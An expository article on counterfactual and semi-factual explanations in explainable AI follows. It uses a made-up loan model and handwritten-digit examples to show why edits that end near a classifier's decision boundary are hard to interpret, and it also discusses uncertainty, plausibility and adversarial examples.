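# Counterfactual and semi-factual explanations near the decision boundary: why low-confidence edits are hard to interpret

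## Counterfactual, semi-factual and borderline edits

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals, or pictures of handwritten digits into the ten digits. Most modern classifiers learn their sorting rule from examples, and the rule often involves so many numbers that nobody can tell from it why the classifier made a particular decision. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of ways to give people such reasons. One popular way is to edit the input, run the classifier again and report the result. If the decision changes, the edited input is a counterfactual explanation ("if only you had asked for less, the bank would have approved the loan"). If the decision stays the same, it is a semi-factual explanation ("even if you had asked for less, the bank would still have refused").

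Many counterfactual and semi-factual edits end very close to the decision boundary, where the classifier is barely confident in its output and the edited input can look like a mix of both classes. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should end there.

### A loan model and its boundary

A classifier usually computes a numerical score before it outputs a class. In the simplest case, described in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), there are two classes, and the sign of the score decides the class. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary between the two classes.

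A made-up loan model shows how this works. It looks at two features, the applicant's income and the size of the loan, both in thousands of dollars, and computes

z = 1 + 0.1 × income − 0.2 × loan.

It then turns the score z into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e^−z). This formula maps every score to a value between 0 and 1, and a score of zero becomes 0.5. The bank approves when the probability is above 0.5. An applicant with an income of 40 who asks for 30 gets z = 1 + 4 − 6 = −1 and a probability of 0.27, so the bank refuses. The table shows what happens if the same applicant asks for less.

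| Loan | Score z | Probability of approval | Decision | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −1.00 | 0.27 | refusal | none (the original) |
| 26 | −0.20 | 0.45 | refusal | semi-factual |
| 25.1 | −0.02 | 0.495 | refusal | semi-factual, only just |
| 24.9 | 0.02 | 0.505 | approval | counterfactual, only just |
| 15 | 2.00 | 0.88 | approval | counterfactual |

The rows for 25.1 and 24.9 are $200 apart and their probabilities differ by one percentage point, yet the decisions are opposite.

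An edit changes the application and leaves the boundary where it is. People sometimes say that an edit "moves the boundary", which is imprecise and causes confusion. Training fixes the numbers 1, 0.1 and −0.2, which determine the boundary, the line where loan = 5 + 0.5 × income. For an income of 40, the boundary is at a loan of 25, so asking for 24.9 instead of 30 takes the application across it.

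The boundary moves only when somebody changes the model. If the bank retrains it and the constant falls from 1 to 0.9, the boundary for an income of 40 moves to a loan of 24.5. The probability for the 24.9 request then drops from 0.505 to 0.48, so the bank refuses it, although the application has not changed. The request for 15 is still approved, with a probability of 0.87.

### "If only"

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, write the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation as an optimization problem: given a classifier h and an original input x, find the change δ with the lowest cost θ(δ) such that h(x ⊕ δ) = y. Here ⊕ means applying the change to the input, and y is the target class. An edit is valid if it reaches the target class, and validity has no degrees, so 24.9 and 15 are equally valid in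 the loan example.

The cost can be defined in different ways. Many implementations use the distance between the original and the edited input, and researchers call an edit with a small distance proximate. The closest edit depends on which features may change. If only the loan may change, the applicant has to reduce it by 5 to reach the boundary. If only income may change, it has to rise by 10. If both may change and the cost is ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest point on the boundary is an income of 42 and a loan of 26, about 4.5 units away. But the applicant may find it much harder to earn an extra $2,000 than to accept a smaller loan. Artelt and colleagues accordingly call the cost highly specific to the domain. For models that may change later, they also give a stricter version of the problem, in which the edit has to reach the target class under every plausible version of the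 model. The request for 24.9 doesn't meet this requirement if the retrained model above is one of the plausible versions.

Not every definition of a counterfactual requires minimal cost. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* separates strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the solution to the minimization problem, so no smaller edit would have changed the decision. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different label. The request for 15 is a weak counterfactual, since it doesn't show whether 20 would have been enough (it would, with a probability of 0.73). The paper adds that practical algorithms do not solve the minimization problem exactly, so many of the counterfactuals users see are weak. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) states that there is no single definition of a counterfactual. It lists properties that a definition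 might require, including a guaranteed change of decision and an explanation that shares no feature value with the original. For comparing places where an edit might stop, it is useful to count any edited input that gets a different decision as a counterfactual, however far it is from the original.

### "Even if"

The word "semifactual" comes from philosophy. In a 1947 essay on counterfactual conditionals, Nelson Goodman used it for a conditional whose first part is false and whose second part is true. In his example, nobody struck a match and it did not light, but even if somebody had struck it, it still would not have lit. The loan case has the same form, because the applicant did not ask for 26 and the bank did refuse.

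Aryal and Keane point out in their survey, *Even If Explanations*, that philosophers have argued about whether semi-factuals really differ from other counterfactuals. Psychologists, though, have found that the two affect people differently. In XAI the distinction is simple, because it depends only on whether the model's output changed.

A good semi-factual is harder to define. Artelt and colleagues say that no formalization is universally accepted, and they describe two conflicting aims: to change the input as much as possible without changing the outcome, and to change few features so that a person can follow the explanation. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, give a definition with four conditions. The edited input must have the same prediction as the original, differ from it on a key feature (ideally just one), stay close to it on all the others, and be plausible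 given the data.

Their loan example shows how differently the two kinds of explanation use distance. A bank refuses a customer a $70,000 loan. The counterfactual is that the bank would have approved $68,000, which is informative because the change is so small. The semi-factual, from a separate version of the case, is that the bank would still have refused $10,000. This is informative because the change is so large. If even $10,000 is too much, the amount is probably not the main problem.

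A large change does not always make a semi-factual informative, however. In the made-up model, the applicant who asked for 30 could ask for 300 and still be refused, but the applicant learns nothing from this because a bigger request was never going to help. Some methods therefore accept only changes that do not increase the distance to the boundary. The survey by Aryal and Keane similarly ranks semi-factuals higher when they are further from the original and nearer to the boundary. If both edits leave a refusal in place, "even if you trebled your income" is therefore better than "even if you doubled it".

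Taken literally, the two definitions lead to loans only a few dollars apart, on either side of the approval boundary at 25. The counterfactual is the smallest change that gets the application approved, so it lies just below 25, and 24.99 is a better answer than 24.9. The semi-factual is the largest change toward approval that still leaves the application rejected, so it lies just above 25, and 25.01 is a better answer than 25.1.

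This does not happen to every semi-factual. Suppose an applicant with an income of 40 wants to borrow 70. Doubling the income to 80 only raises the score from −9 to −5, and the probability of approval stays under 0.01. The semi-factual "Even if you earned twice as much, the bank would still refuse" is therefore true by a wide margin.

### Borderline edits

A borderline edit ends close to the decision boundary, on either side, so the model is barely confident. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to a class. The requests for 25.1 and 24.9 are both borderline, even though one is a semi-factual and the other a counterfactual. There is no agreed cut-off, so the request for 26, at 0.45, could reasonably be classed as borderline or not.

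Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, worked with a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. In one example, the network correctly reads a 9, and their method alters features towards the values typical of a 4, stopping before the decision changes. This opens the loop at the top of the digit until it looks more like a 4, but the network still outputs 9. The edited image is meant to show that the digit would still be a 9 even if the loop had been this open. A person who looks at it sees mixed features, because the remains of the loop suggest a 9 and the gap at the top suggests a 4.

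Mixed features and low confidence often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The same paper shows an 8 that the network had misclassified as a 3. A method that made the smallest possible edit corrected the output to 8 with changes that no person could detect. A digit can also look ambiguous to people even though the model gives it a high probability. Whether an edit is borderline depends on the model's output, so a viewer cannot always tell from the picture.

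With more than two classes, closeness to the boundary is better measured by the gap between the top two class probabilities than by distance from 0.5. A digit classifier divides its probability among ten classes and predicts the one with the largest share, which in principle can be anything above 0.10. An image can be classified as a 9 with a probability of only 0.40 if 4 gets 0.35 and the other eight digits split the remaining 0.25. The gap is then 0.05. An edit can also change the decision without reaching its target class. Someone who opens the loop of a 9 to get a 4 might find that the network outputs a 7 on the way.

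### Uncertainty, plausibility and faithfulness

A probability near 0.5 can reflect aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when an input fits more than one class. For example, if the bank's records include many people who earned 40 and borrowed 25, and half of them repaid, more records of the same kind will not make it clear whether the next such person will repay. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model has seen little data like the input, and more such data would reduce it.

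We cannot tell the two kinds apart from the loan model's single number, which sometimes doesn't reflect the second kind at all. An income of 2,000 and a loan of 500 give a score of 101 and a probability of practically 1, even if the bank has never lent to anyone like that. A confident output can therefore be wrong. Kenny and Keane acknowledge that researchers do not consider the raw probabilities from a network like theirs a reliable measure of its certainty.

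One of the measures applied to the edited pictures was Monte Carlo dropout, a common method for detecting inputs unlike the training data. It runs the network many times on the same picture, in this case 1,000, and switches off a random part of the network on each run. A picture that resembles the training data tends to get a similar answer every time. On 163 digit images, the counterfactuals from a method that stopped as soon as the decision changed had an average score of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Those from the paper's own method, which replaces features that would be unusual in the target class, averaged 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.02. So the smallest edits were borderline by this measure too, and the network's answers to them were unstable.

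Kenny and Keane took these figures as evidence about plausibility, which is how much an edited input looks like a real example. Researchers usually estimate it by measuring how close the input is to the training data. The counterfactual "If you earned a million dollars more, you would get the loan" is valid for most loan models but implausible for most applicants.

Faithfulness is a separate quality that measures how far an explanation reflects what the model actually uses, rather than what looks sensible to people. An explanation of the refusal above that cited the applicant's credit history might sound reasonable, but it would be unfaithful because the loan model has no access to credit history. The risk is subtler with edited pictures. If an edit opens a loop and also thickens a stroke, a viewer may attribute the network's response to the loop when the thicker stroke caused it.

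A latent space is the internal numerical representation in which a neural network encodes inputs such as images or text. Each picture becomes a list of numbers, and similar pictures tend to get similar lists. Kenny and Keane edited images in this space, then used a second network to turn the altered numbers back into pictures. A prototype is a typical member of a class, either a real example or an average computed from many. A prototype of the digit 4 has a wide-open top and no trace of a loop, so it is a natural target for an edit meant to end in the middle of the class.

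### Where should an edit stop?

People who design explanations take four main approaches to the range between the original request for 30 and a safe request for 15. Some stop as soon as the decision changes, at about 24.9, because that is the least the applicant would have had to do differently. Others continue well into the target class, to about 15, where the model is confident and the edited input looks like an ordinary member of that class. Those who favour "even if" explanations stop before the decision changes, at 26 or 25.1, to show how much could change without making a difference. And some would show the whole path from 30 to 15, with the model's probability and the reasons for its uncertainty along the way, so that the explanation doesn't depend on a single stopping point.

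## The case for the smallest edit that changes the decision

The standard method for producing counterfactual explanations comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's (2017) paper on data protection law, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They proposed that a company could explain an automated decision, without revealing how its model works, by telling people how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to change. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and they held that an ideal statement changes the facts as little as possible.

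### The closest possible world

The idea of a smallest change goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. Lewis analysed sentences of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened" by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, the sentence is true if C happens in the worlds where A happens and that are otherwise as close as possible to the actual world. To judge "if she had asked for less, the bank would have approved", we imagine that she asks for less while her income and the bank's rules stay the same.

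Explanation methods use Lewis's idea in the opposite direction, starting from the approval and searching for the closest world that contains it. So his account alone cannot determine where an edit should stop. On that account, "If you had asked for 15, the bank would have approved" is just as true as the same sentence with 24.9.

One reason to prefer the smallest edit is that every change in it is necessary, so undoing any one of them would restore the original decision. Suppose an edit to a refused loan application lowers the amount requested and also changes the applicant's postcode, although the lower amount would have been enough. This edit is not the smallest, because lowering the amount alone would also get the loan approved.

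The smallest edit that changes a decision is useful to someone who wants to contest it. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then looked for the smallest edit to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. Once they restricted race to the two values in the data, the edits for both black students in their table changed race to white, while the edits for the three white students left race alone. The network's predictions for the black students therefore depended on race. As the paper points out, an edit that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the decision depends on.

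A counterfactual of this kind describes the model, whether or not the model is right. In the paper's example, a person trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but is not evidence of trustworthiness.

### Few changes

Which edit is closest depends on how distance is measured, and Wachter and colleagues chose a measure that favours edits to few features. They divide the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of its values from their median, and then add up the results. This is the Manhattan distance, scaled by how much each feature usually varies.

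In the loan example, the closest edit by straight-line distance changes both features and has a Manhattan length of 6. Lowering only the loan has a Manhattan length of 5 and raising only the income has a length of 10, so the shortest edit by Manhattan distance is to lower only the loan. Scaling the features can reverse this choice. If incomes typically lie 15 from the median and loans only 5, the income edit has a scaled length of 10/15, or 0.67, and the loan edit has a scaled length of 5/5, or 1, so the smallest edit becomes a pay rise of $10,000.

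The law school data show that a poorly chosen distance can produce implausible edits. With an unscaled squared distance, the closest edit for one student raised a grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, and the edit for another lowered an average from 3.7 to −1.6. Grade averages have a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change of five points counted as small. With the scaled Manhattan distance, all the grade averages stayed the same, and the first student's explanation became a single change in exam score, from 18.3 to 34.9.

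Wachter and colleagues argue that people find an explanation easier to understand when it changes only a few variables. They also give a statistical reason for measuring edits by scaled Manhattan distance. If errors in different features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are exponentially rarer than small ones, the smallest edit that changes the decision is also the most probable combination of errors that would do so. An applicant who suspects a mistake in their records can use that edit to choose which ones to check first.

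### How a search decides where to stop

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, call the method Min-Edit and describe it as the recognised baseline for comparisons. It looks for the edited input that minimizes

(predicted target probability − desired probability)² + λ × distance.

The first term is large when the model's probability for the target class is far from the probability the user asked for. The second is large when the edit is far from the original. The number λ multiplies the second term, so a higher λ penalizes distance more heavily. Wachter and colleagues put λ on the first term instead and raise it until the prediction is close enough to the target, which has the same effect as lowering λ here.

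The table applies this loss to the applicant who asked for 30, with income fixed and distance measured as the reduction in the loan.

| λ | Loan (probability), aiming for 0.5 | Loan (probability), aiming for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30 (0.27), no edit | 21.4 (0.67) |
| 0.01 | 27.1 (0.40) | 19.2 (0.76) |
| 0.001 | 25.2 (0.49) | 15.2 (0.88) |
| 0.0001 | 25.02 (0.499) | 14.2 (0.90) |

Every edit in the middle column still results in a refusal. Close to the target, each further dollar of change barely reduces the first term but adds as much to the distance term as before, so the minimum always lies a little short of the desired probability. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives an exact solution for a linear model when the loss uses the score instead of the probability and squares the straight-line distance. If w is the vector of the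 model's weights and ‖w‖ is its length, the edit covers a fraction ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² + λ) of the gap between the original score and the target score, which is less than 1 for any positive λ.

Someone who wants a valid counterfactual therefore has to add a stopping rule or aim past the boundary. The simplest rule is to move in small steps and stop at the first one that changes the decision. Revise, a method that edits images in a latent space, works this way, according to Delaney and colleagues. This rule leaves the result just past the boundary. In the loan model, the probability of approval rises by at most 0.005 for every $100 cut from the loan. If the search moves in steps of $100, the last refused request has a probability of at most 0.5, so the first approved one has a probability of at most 0.505.

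Designers who aim for a set probability choose how confident the model will be after the edit, and some choose 0.5. Wachter and colleagues used a network that predicts diabetes risk and asked what would have to be different for a woman to have a risk score of 0.5. The three edited records they print all score 0.51, and one of them reaches that score with an insulin level of 154.3. These edits show what a risk near the midpoint looks like, but whether they change a classification depends on the starting score. If the threshold is 0.5, an edit that lowers a woman's score from 0.7 to 0.51 stops just short of changing her classification.

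Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, chose a stopping point between these two. They object to aiming for a probability near 1 because a valid counterfactual only has to cross the threshold, and a higher target encourages large changes that people will find harder to make. When approval is the target, their loss replaces the squared term with max(0, 1 − z), where z is the model's score. This penalty falls steadily until the score reaches 1, a probability of 0.73, and is zero from there on. In the loan example, it falls by 0.2 for every $1,000 taken off the loan, so the edit reduces the loan from $30,000 to $20,000 if λ is below 0.2 and leaves it at $30,000 if λ is above 0.2.

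### The price of confidence

The loan model makes it possible to calculate what each extra bit of confidence costs the applicant. To get a probability p, the score has to equal the logit of p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The applicant starts at a score of −1, and every $1,000 off the loan adds 0.2. The loan therefore has to fall by

(logit(p) + 1)/0.2

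thousand dollars.

| Wanted probability | Logit | Fall in the loan | Loan left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 28.0 | 2.0 |

Near the boundary, the applicant must reduce the loan request by about $200 to gain another percentage point of approval probability. The reduction rises to about $560 at a probability of 0.9 and about $5,000 at 0.99. An applicant who wanted near-certainty would end up with a loan of $2,000. A probability of 0.995 is unreachable, because even a request for nothing scores 5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.993.

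The same relation holds for linear models in general. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) shows that the closest counterfactual to an input is its perpendicular projection onto the decision boundary. An input's score is ‖w‖ times its distance from the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, so confidence depends only on that distance and grows with it. The smallest edit that changes the decision therefore ends where the model is least confident, and greater confidence requires a larger edit. In non-linear models, the score may instead level off or fall again beyond the boundary.

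### Advice that asks for no more than necessary

The low confidence of a borderline edit may not matter to someone who wants a different decision, because the bank approves at 0.505 just as it does at 0.99. An applicant who needs as much money as possible benefits from knowing that the limit is about 25, which the smallest edit shows. An edit that ends at 15 doesn't show that limit, and an applicant who followed it would borrow $9,900 less than the bank was willing to lend.

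The threshold is also better defined than any higher target. Suppose a second bank doubles all the numbers in the loan model, including the constant. Every score doubles and none changes sign, so the two banks make the same decision about every applicant, and the limit for this applicant is still 25. But the second bank's model reaches a probability of 0.9 after a reduction of 10.5, while the first bank's reaches it after a reduction of 16. If the explanations targeted 0.9, the same applicant would get different advice from two banks with identical lending policies.

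This is probably the strongest argument for the smallest edit, but it depends on several conditions. The bank has to keep its model unchanged, because even slight retraining can turn 24.9 back into a refusal. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could freeze the model for the person concerned, or promise by contract to honour the counterfactual for a set time. The distance also has to reflect what people can actually do. Mothilal and colleagues count any change of category as a distance of 1, even though a new degree takes years, and they warn that editing features independently may produce advice to get a higher degree and become younger. Wachter and colleagues also say that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, and that several different nearby edits may serve people better.

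The applicant also has to know that the edit is the smallest before she can infer that every combination of changes to income and loan with a shorter straight-line length still ends in refusal. Strictly speaking, there may be no closest counterfactual, since the bank refuses at exactly 25 but approves at 24.99, 24.999 and so on without end. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* by moving the edit slightly over the line.

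In practice, it is hard to be sure that an edit is the smallest. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that mixed integer programming, an exact optimization technique, may be workable only for certain types of classifier. Artelt and colleagues review the theoretical results and find that computing the smallest edit is computationally hard for most kinds of model. Exceptions include decision trees and monotonic classifiers, such as the loan model, in which raising a given feature always moves the score in the same direction. Most methods in use are heuristics, which do not guarantee the smallest edit.

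Even a valid edit may reveal little about nearby inputs. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the decision. They prove that counterfactuals are uninformative by this measure if all we know about the model is that its score is a differentiable function. Such a score can change arbitrarily fast, so we can't infer the decision at 24.8 from an approval at 24.9. Counterfactuals become informative if the score is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its rate of change has a fixed limit. The loan applicant can infer that 20 is safe only if the bank tells her that its model is simple.

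One remedy is to report a range, such as "anything up to 24.9", which keeps the threshold and also shows what lies beyond it. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared ranges with single points in a study of 236 people who estimated house prices with a model's help. People who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true prices than those who got no explanation, but people who saw single counterfactuals did not (p = 0.079, above the usual cut-off of 0.05). The difference between ranges and single points was not significant, so the study is weak evidence that ranges are better.

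### From loans to pixels

Most of this defence depends on features that have names and that somebody might want to change. "Ask for $5,100 less" is an instruction, and the amount matters to the person who has to follow it. A picture of a handwritten digit, by contrast, has hundreds of pixels that mean nothing individually, and nobody is trying to turn a 9 into a 4 with the smallest possible edit.

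Small changes also add up across many features. For example, suppose a linear model classifies a picture with 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and gives every pixel a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If the score is −1, shifting every pixel by 0.013 in the favourable direction raises it by 1.02, which changes the decision without visibly changing the picture. If some weights were slightly larger than the rest, minimizing the Manhattan distance would concentrate the change on about ten pixels, and a viewer would see a few specks. Both edits are valid and minimal under their own distance, but neither gives a person a readable reason for the decision.

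Researchers in computer security look for such edits to fool classifiers, and call them adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that one standard definition of these attacks, the smallest change to an image that changes its class, also describes a counterfactual. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) finds that the two kinds of method solve the same objective, so their implementations don't precisely distinguish them. Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that a counterfactual has to come from a world that is possible as well as close, and that counterfactuals would not reliably explain images until researchers could characterize what real images look like. Delaney and colleagues later found that people who edit images themselves do not make minimal changes.

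### Methods that still minimize distance

Artelt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the basic formulation, the smallest change that reaches the target class, is still widely used. For models with a usable gradient, most researchers solve some version of the weighted loss above. For decision trees and categorical features, they often use evolutionary methods, which generate many candidate edits, keep the best and vary them again. Röber and colleagues report that almost all methods return a single point near the original and across the boundary.

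Newer methods that guard against changes to the model mostly still seek the smallest edit, but require that it also change the decision under the changed model. If the loan model and its retrained version are the only two possibilities, that edit puts the request just below 24.5. The current model gives that request a probability of about 0.53, and the retrained one barely more than 0.5.

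## Why an edit that barely changes the decision is hard to read

A loan request that the bank approves with a probability of 0.505 is a valid counterfactual, but the applicant may still learn the wrong thing from it. The same is true of a semi-factual that stops just short of the boundary, and of an edited picture on either side. There are several reasons for this, and the obvious remedies (displaying the model's probability, making a larger edit or adding a second example) each address only some of them.

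### Nearly identical loans, opposite explanations

Kenny and Keane illustrate the two kinds of explanation with two sentences about a refused loan. In the counterfactual, the applicant would have succeeded with "a slightly lower amount". In the semi-factual, the bank would have refused a slightly lower amount too. Both sentences can be true of the same person, although they look contradictory. In the loan model, an applicant with an income of 40 who asked for 25.2 would still be refused at 25.1 but approved at 24.9.

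Every $1,000 changes the score by 0.2, so the size of the loan matters equally at 25.1 and 24.9. But "even if you had asked for 25.1" suggests that size was not the problem, while "if only you had asked for 24.9" suggests that it was. Kenny and Keane also note that semi-factuals can make a decision seem incontestable, which would be unfortunate here, since a request for 25.1 is only just over $100 too high.

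Showing the applicant the probabilities, 0.495 and 0.505, removes most of this difficulty, as long as they know that the bank approves anything above 0.5. A second example works at least as well, because "refused at 25.1, approved at 24.9" shows the applicant where the threshold is without using probabilities.

A larger edit helps only with the counterfactual, because a larger cut that still ends in refusal makes the semi-factual more borderline.

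### Evidence that the edit leaves in place

An edit can change a decision while much of the evidence for the original class remains. Suppose a lender's model adds up the evidence from several features, and an applicant starts with a score of −2.0. Asking for a smaller loan adds 1.2 to the score, and adding a guarantor adds 0.9. Together they bring the score to 0.1, so the model approves the loan, with a predicted probability of 0.52. But a past default still contributes −1.5 to the score.

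| Edit | Score | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| A | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| B | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| C removed | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| B, and C removed | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| A, and C removed | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| A and B, and C removed | 1.6 | 0.83 |

The explanation shows the applicant A and B, and she may think either change is enough, although A alone gives only 0.31 and B alone 0.25. It omits C, even though removing C would raise her score more than either of the other changes. The search may have left C unchanged because nobody can undo a past default, but the applicant still doesn't learn that C counts most against her.

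In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) call an edit irreducible if no smaller part of it would change the class. A and B together are irreducible. Their method divides a picture into segments and covers them up until the class changes. In one example, a network classified a photograph of a chihuahua as a French bulldog after the method replaced two of its 37 segments, both near the nose, with a flat colour. When they tested the method on 100 pictures of cats, 96 of the explanations were irreducible and two were not. They could not check the other two in the time allowed, because an explanation with 23 segments has more than eight million subsets.

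The applicant can see from a displayed probability of 0.52 that something is still lowering her score, but not what it is. Also removing C eliminates the remaining evidence against her and raises the probability to 0.83, but a reader who sees all three changes may wrongly conclude that each was necessary, when any two would have been enough. The most useful addition is a second example in which changing A alone still leads to a refusal, at 0.31. This corrects the belief that a smaller loan is sufficient, but the applicant needs another example to find out about C.

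### What the model outputs and what a person sees

An applicant can check whether a loan is smaller, but a person has to judge an edited picture by eye. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) say that explanations should not be ambiguous. They call an input ambiguous if the model may classify it with low confidence or if it resembles more than one class. They give the example of a 9 edited towards a 4 that could be either digit.

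But low confidence and mixed features can occur separately, so all four combinations are possible when an edit takes a picture to a target class:

| Model's confidence in the target class | A person sees the original class or a mixture | A person sees the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A half-open 9 that could be a 4, or a 9 with invisible pixel changes that only just produce the output 4 | A clear 8 that the model had mistaken for a 3 and now only just classifies correctly |
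| High | An adversarial example, such as a 9 with no visible change that the model confidently classifies as a 4 | An ordinary-looking 4 |

A network's low confidence does not reliably predict whether people will see a mixture of digits. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 20,000 images of digits on which either one network was undecided or two networks confidently disagreed, then asked 246 people which digit they saw. People agreed almost completely on about half of the images, though with only about six answers per image, some of that agreement must be due to chance. How often people disagreed depended heavily on the pair of digits. More than 35% of the images made for 4 and 9 divided people between those two digits, compared with fewer than 3% for 2 and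 9. Kenny and Keane, and Schut and colleagues, both used a 9 and a 4 in their illustrations, so their examples probably make mixed features look more common than they are.

For one of the networks, the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08, and it rose to 0.74 after the researchers retrained the network on people's answers. Digits may also be unusually clear-cut. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) used faces that a network rated as both fearful and surprised, and people disagreed about most of them.

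The size of the visible change is also a poor guide to the model's probability. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) edited photographs of celebrities to change a smile detector's output. They aimed for a probability of 0.75 if the detector had found no smile and 0.25 if it had found one, so every target was equally far from 0.5. Of the six faces they show, three changed obviously and three changed so subtly that a viewer has to look closely to notice.

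Displaying the probability reveals this kind of mismatch but doesn't explain it. If a picture still looks like a 9 but the caption shows a probability of 0.99 for 4, the viewer knows that the model has responded to something, but not to what. A larger edit helps only if people can see the extra change. Goldwasser and Hooker warn that following the model's gradient pixel by pixel tends to produce imperceptible changes, and they edit a latent representation instead.

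Latent edits are harder to interpret because encoding and decoding a picture can change it before any edit is made. In one example, a network classified a 6 as a 0 and gave 6 a probability of 0.15. Encoding and decoding the picture raised this to 0.27, so a viewer who compares the original with the final picture sees the effects of both the reconstruction and the edit. Later editing steps also had less effect. The probability of a 6 was 0.65 after 500 steps and only 0.70 after 1,000.

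A second example, such as a real 4 from the training data, shows the viewer what the target class looks like, but not whether the model responded to the open loop or to a few specks beside it.

### Borderline edits and adversarial examples

The same optimization can produce a counterfactual and an adversarial example, so some researchers have concluded that they are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent but differ in what the features mean to people. For example, people can make sense of a change in income as an explanation, but not a change in the brightness of a single pixel.

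Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, uses a thought experiment to reject the equivalence between the two. In it, a classifier gives the correct answer for every input that has one. For a picture of a 3, the closest input with a different label might be a 9 that looks much like it. That 9 is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because the classifier labels it correctly. An input counts as adversarial only if the model misclassifies it, and counterfactuals don't have to meet that condition.

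He also notes that adversarial examples exist for features with clear meanings. In his example, a loan applicant gets approved by declaring two more pets than she has, a detail the bank probably won't check. This is a good objection to using meaning alone to make the distinction, although pixels are still just as hard to interpret.

If adversarial examples are defined by the model's error, they differ from borderline edits, which depend only on its confidence. When a picture still looks like a perfect 9 and the model outputs 4, the model is wrong whether the probability it gives to 4 is 0.51 or 0.99. However, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) observes that attackers often aim far beyond the boundary to get a highly confident mistake. One reason, according to Freiesleben, is that adversarial examples further from the boundary are more likely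 to fool other models as well.

Freiesleben allows that some inputs have no true label, because even experts disagree about them. If people can't agree whether the half-open 9 is a 4 or a 9, nobody can say that the output 4 is a mistake, so the picture is not clearly an adversarial example.

Schut and colleagues point out that many adversarial changes are easy to see, so a visible edit may still be adversarial. Freiesleben reproduces a picture of a 0 surrounded by random dots, which a network classified as a 5. Anyone can see the dots, but the digit still looks like a 0.

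Freiesleben argues that small image edits often cause mistakes because training pictures cover only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and pictures from different classes are far apart. The closest input with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. He also discusses a very different account by Ilyas and colleagues, who believe that models learn patterns that do predict the class but that people don't use. If they are right, an edit that nobody can interpret may still be a faithful explanation.

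### Two causes of a probability near 0.5

The loan model gives a probability of exactly 0.5 both to an applicant with an income of 40 who asks for 25 and to one with an income of 2,000 who asks for 1,005. The first 0.5 may reflect aleatoric uncertainty, a real overlap between good and bad loans. If the bank has no records like the second application, the second 0.5 reflects only where the formula places the boundary.

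*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the examples of a digit classifier shown a shape between a 1 and a 7, or a picture of clothing. Most neural network classifiers end with a softmax, a formula that turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. According to the paper, a softmax can learn to give intermediate probabilities where classes overlap, but it does not become less confident far from the training data. The picture of clothing may therefore get a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

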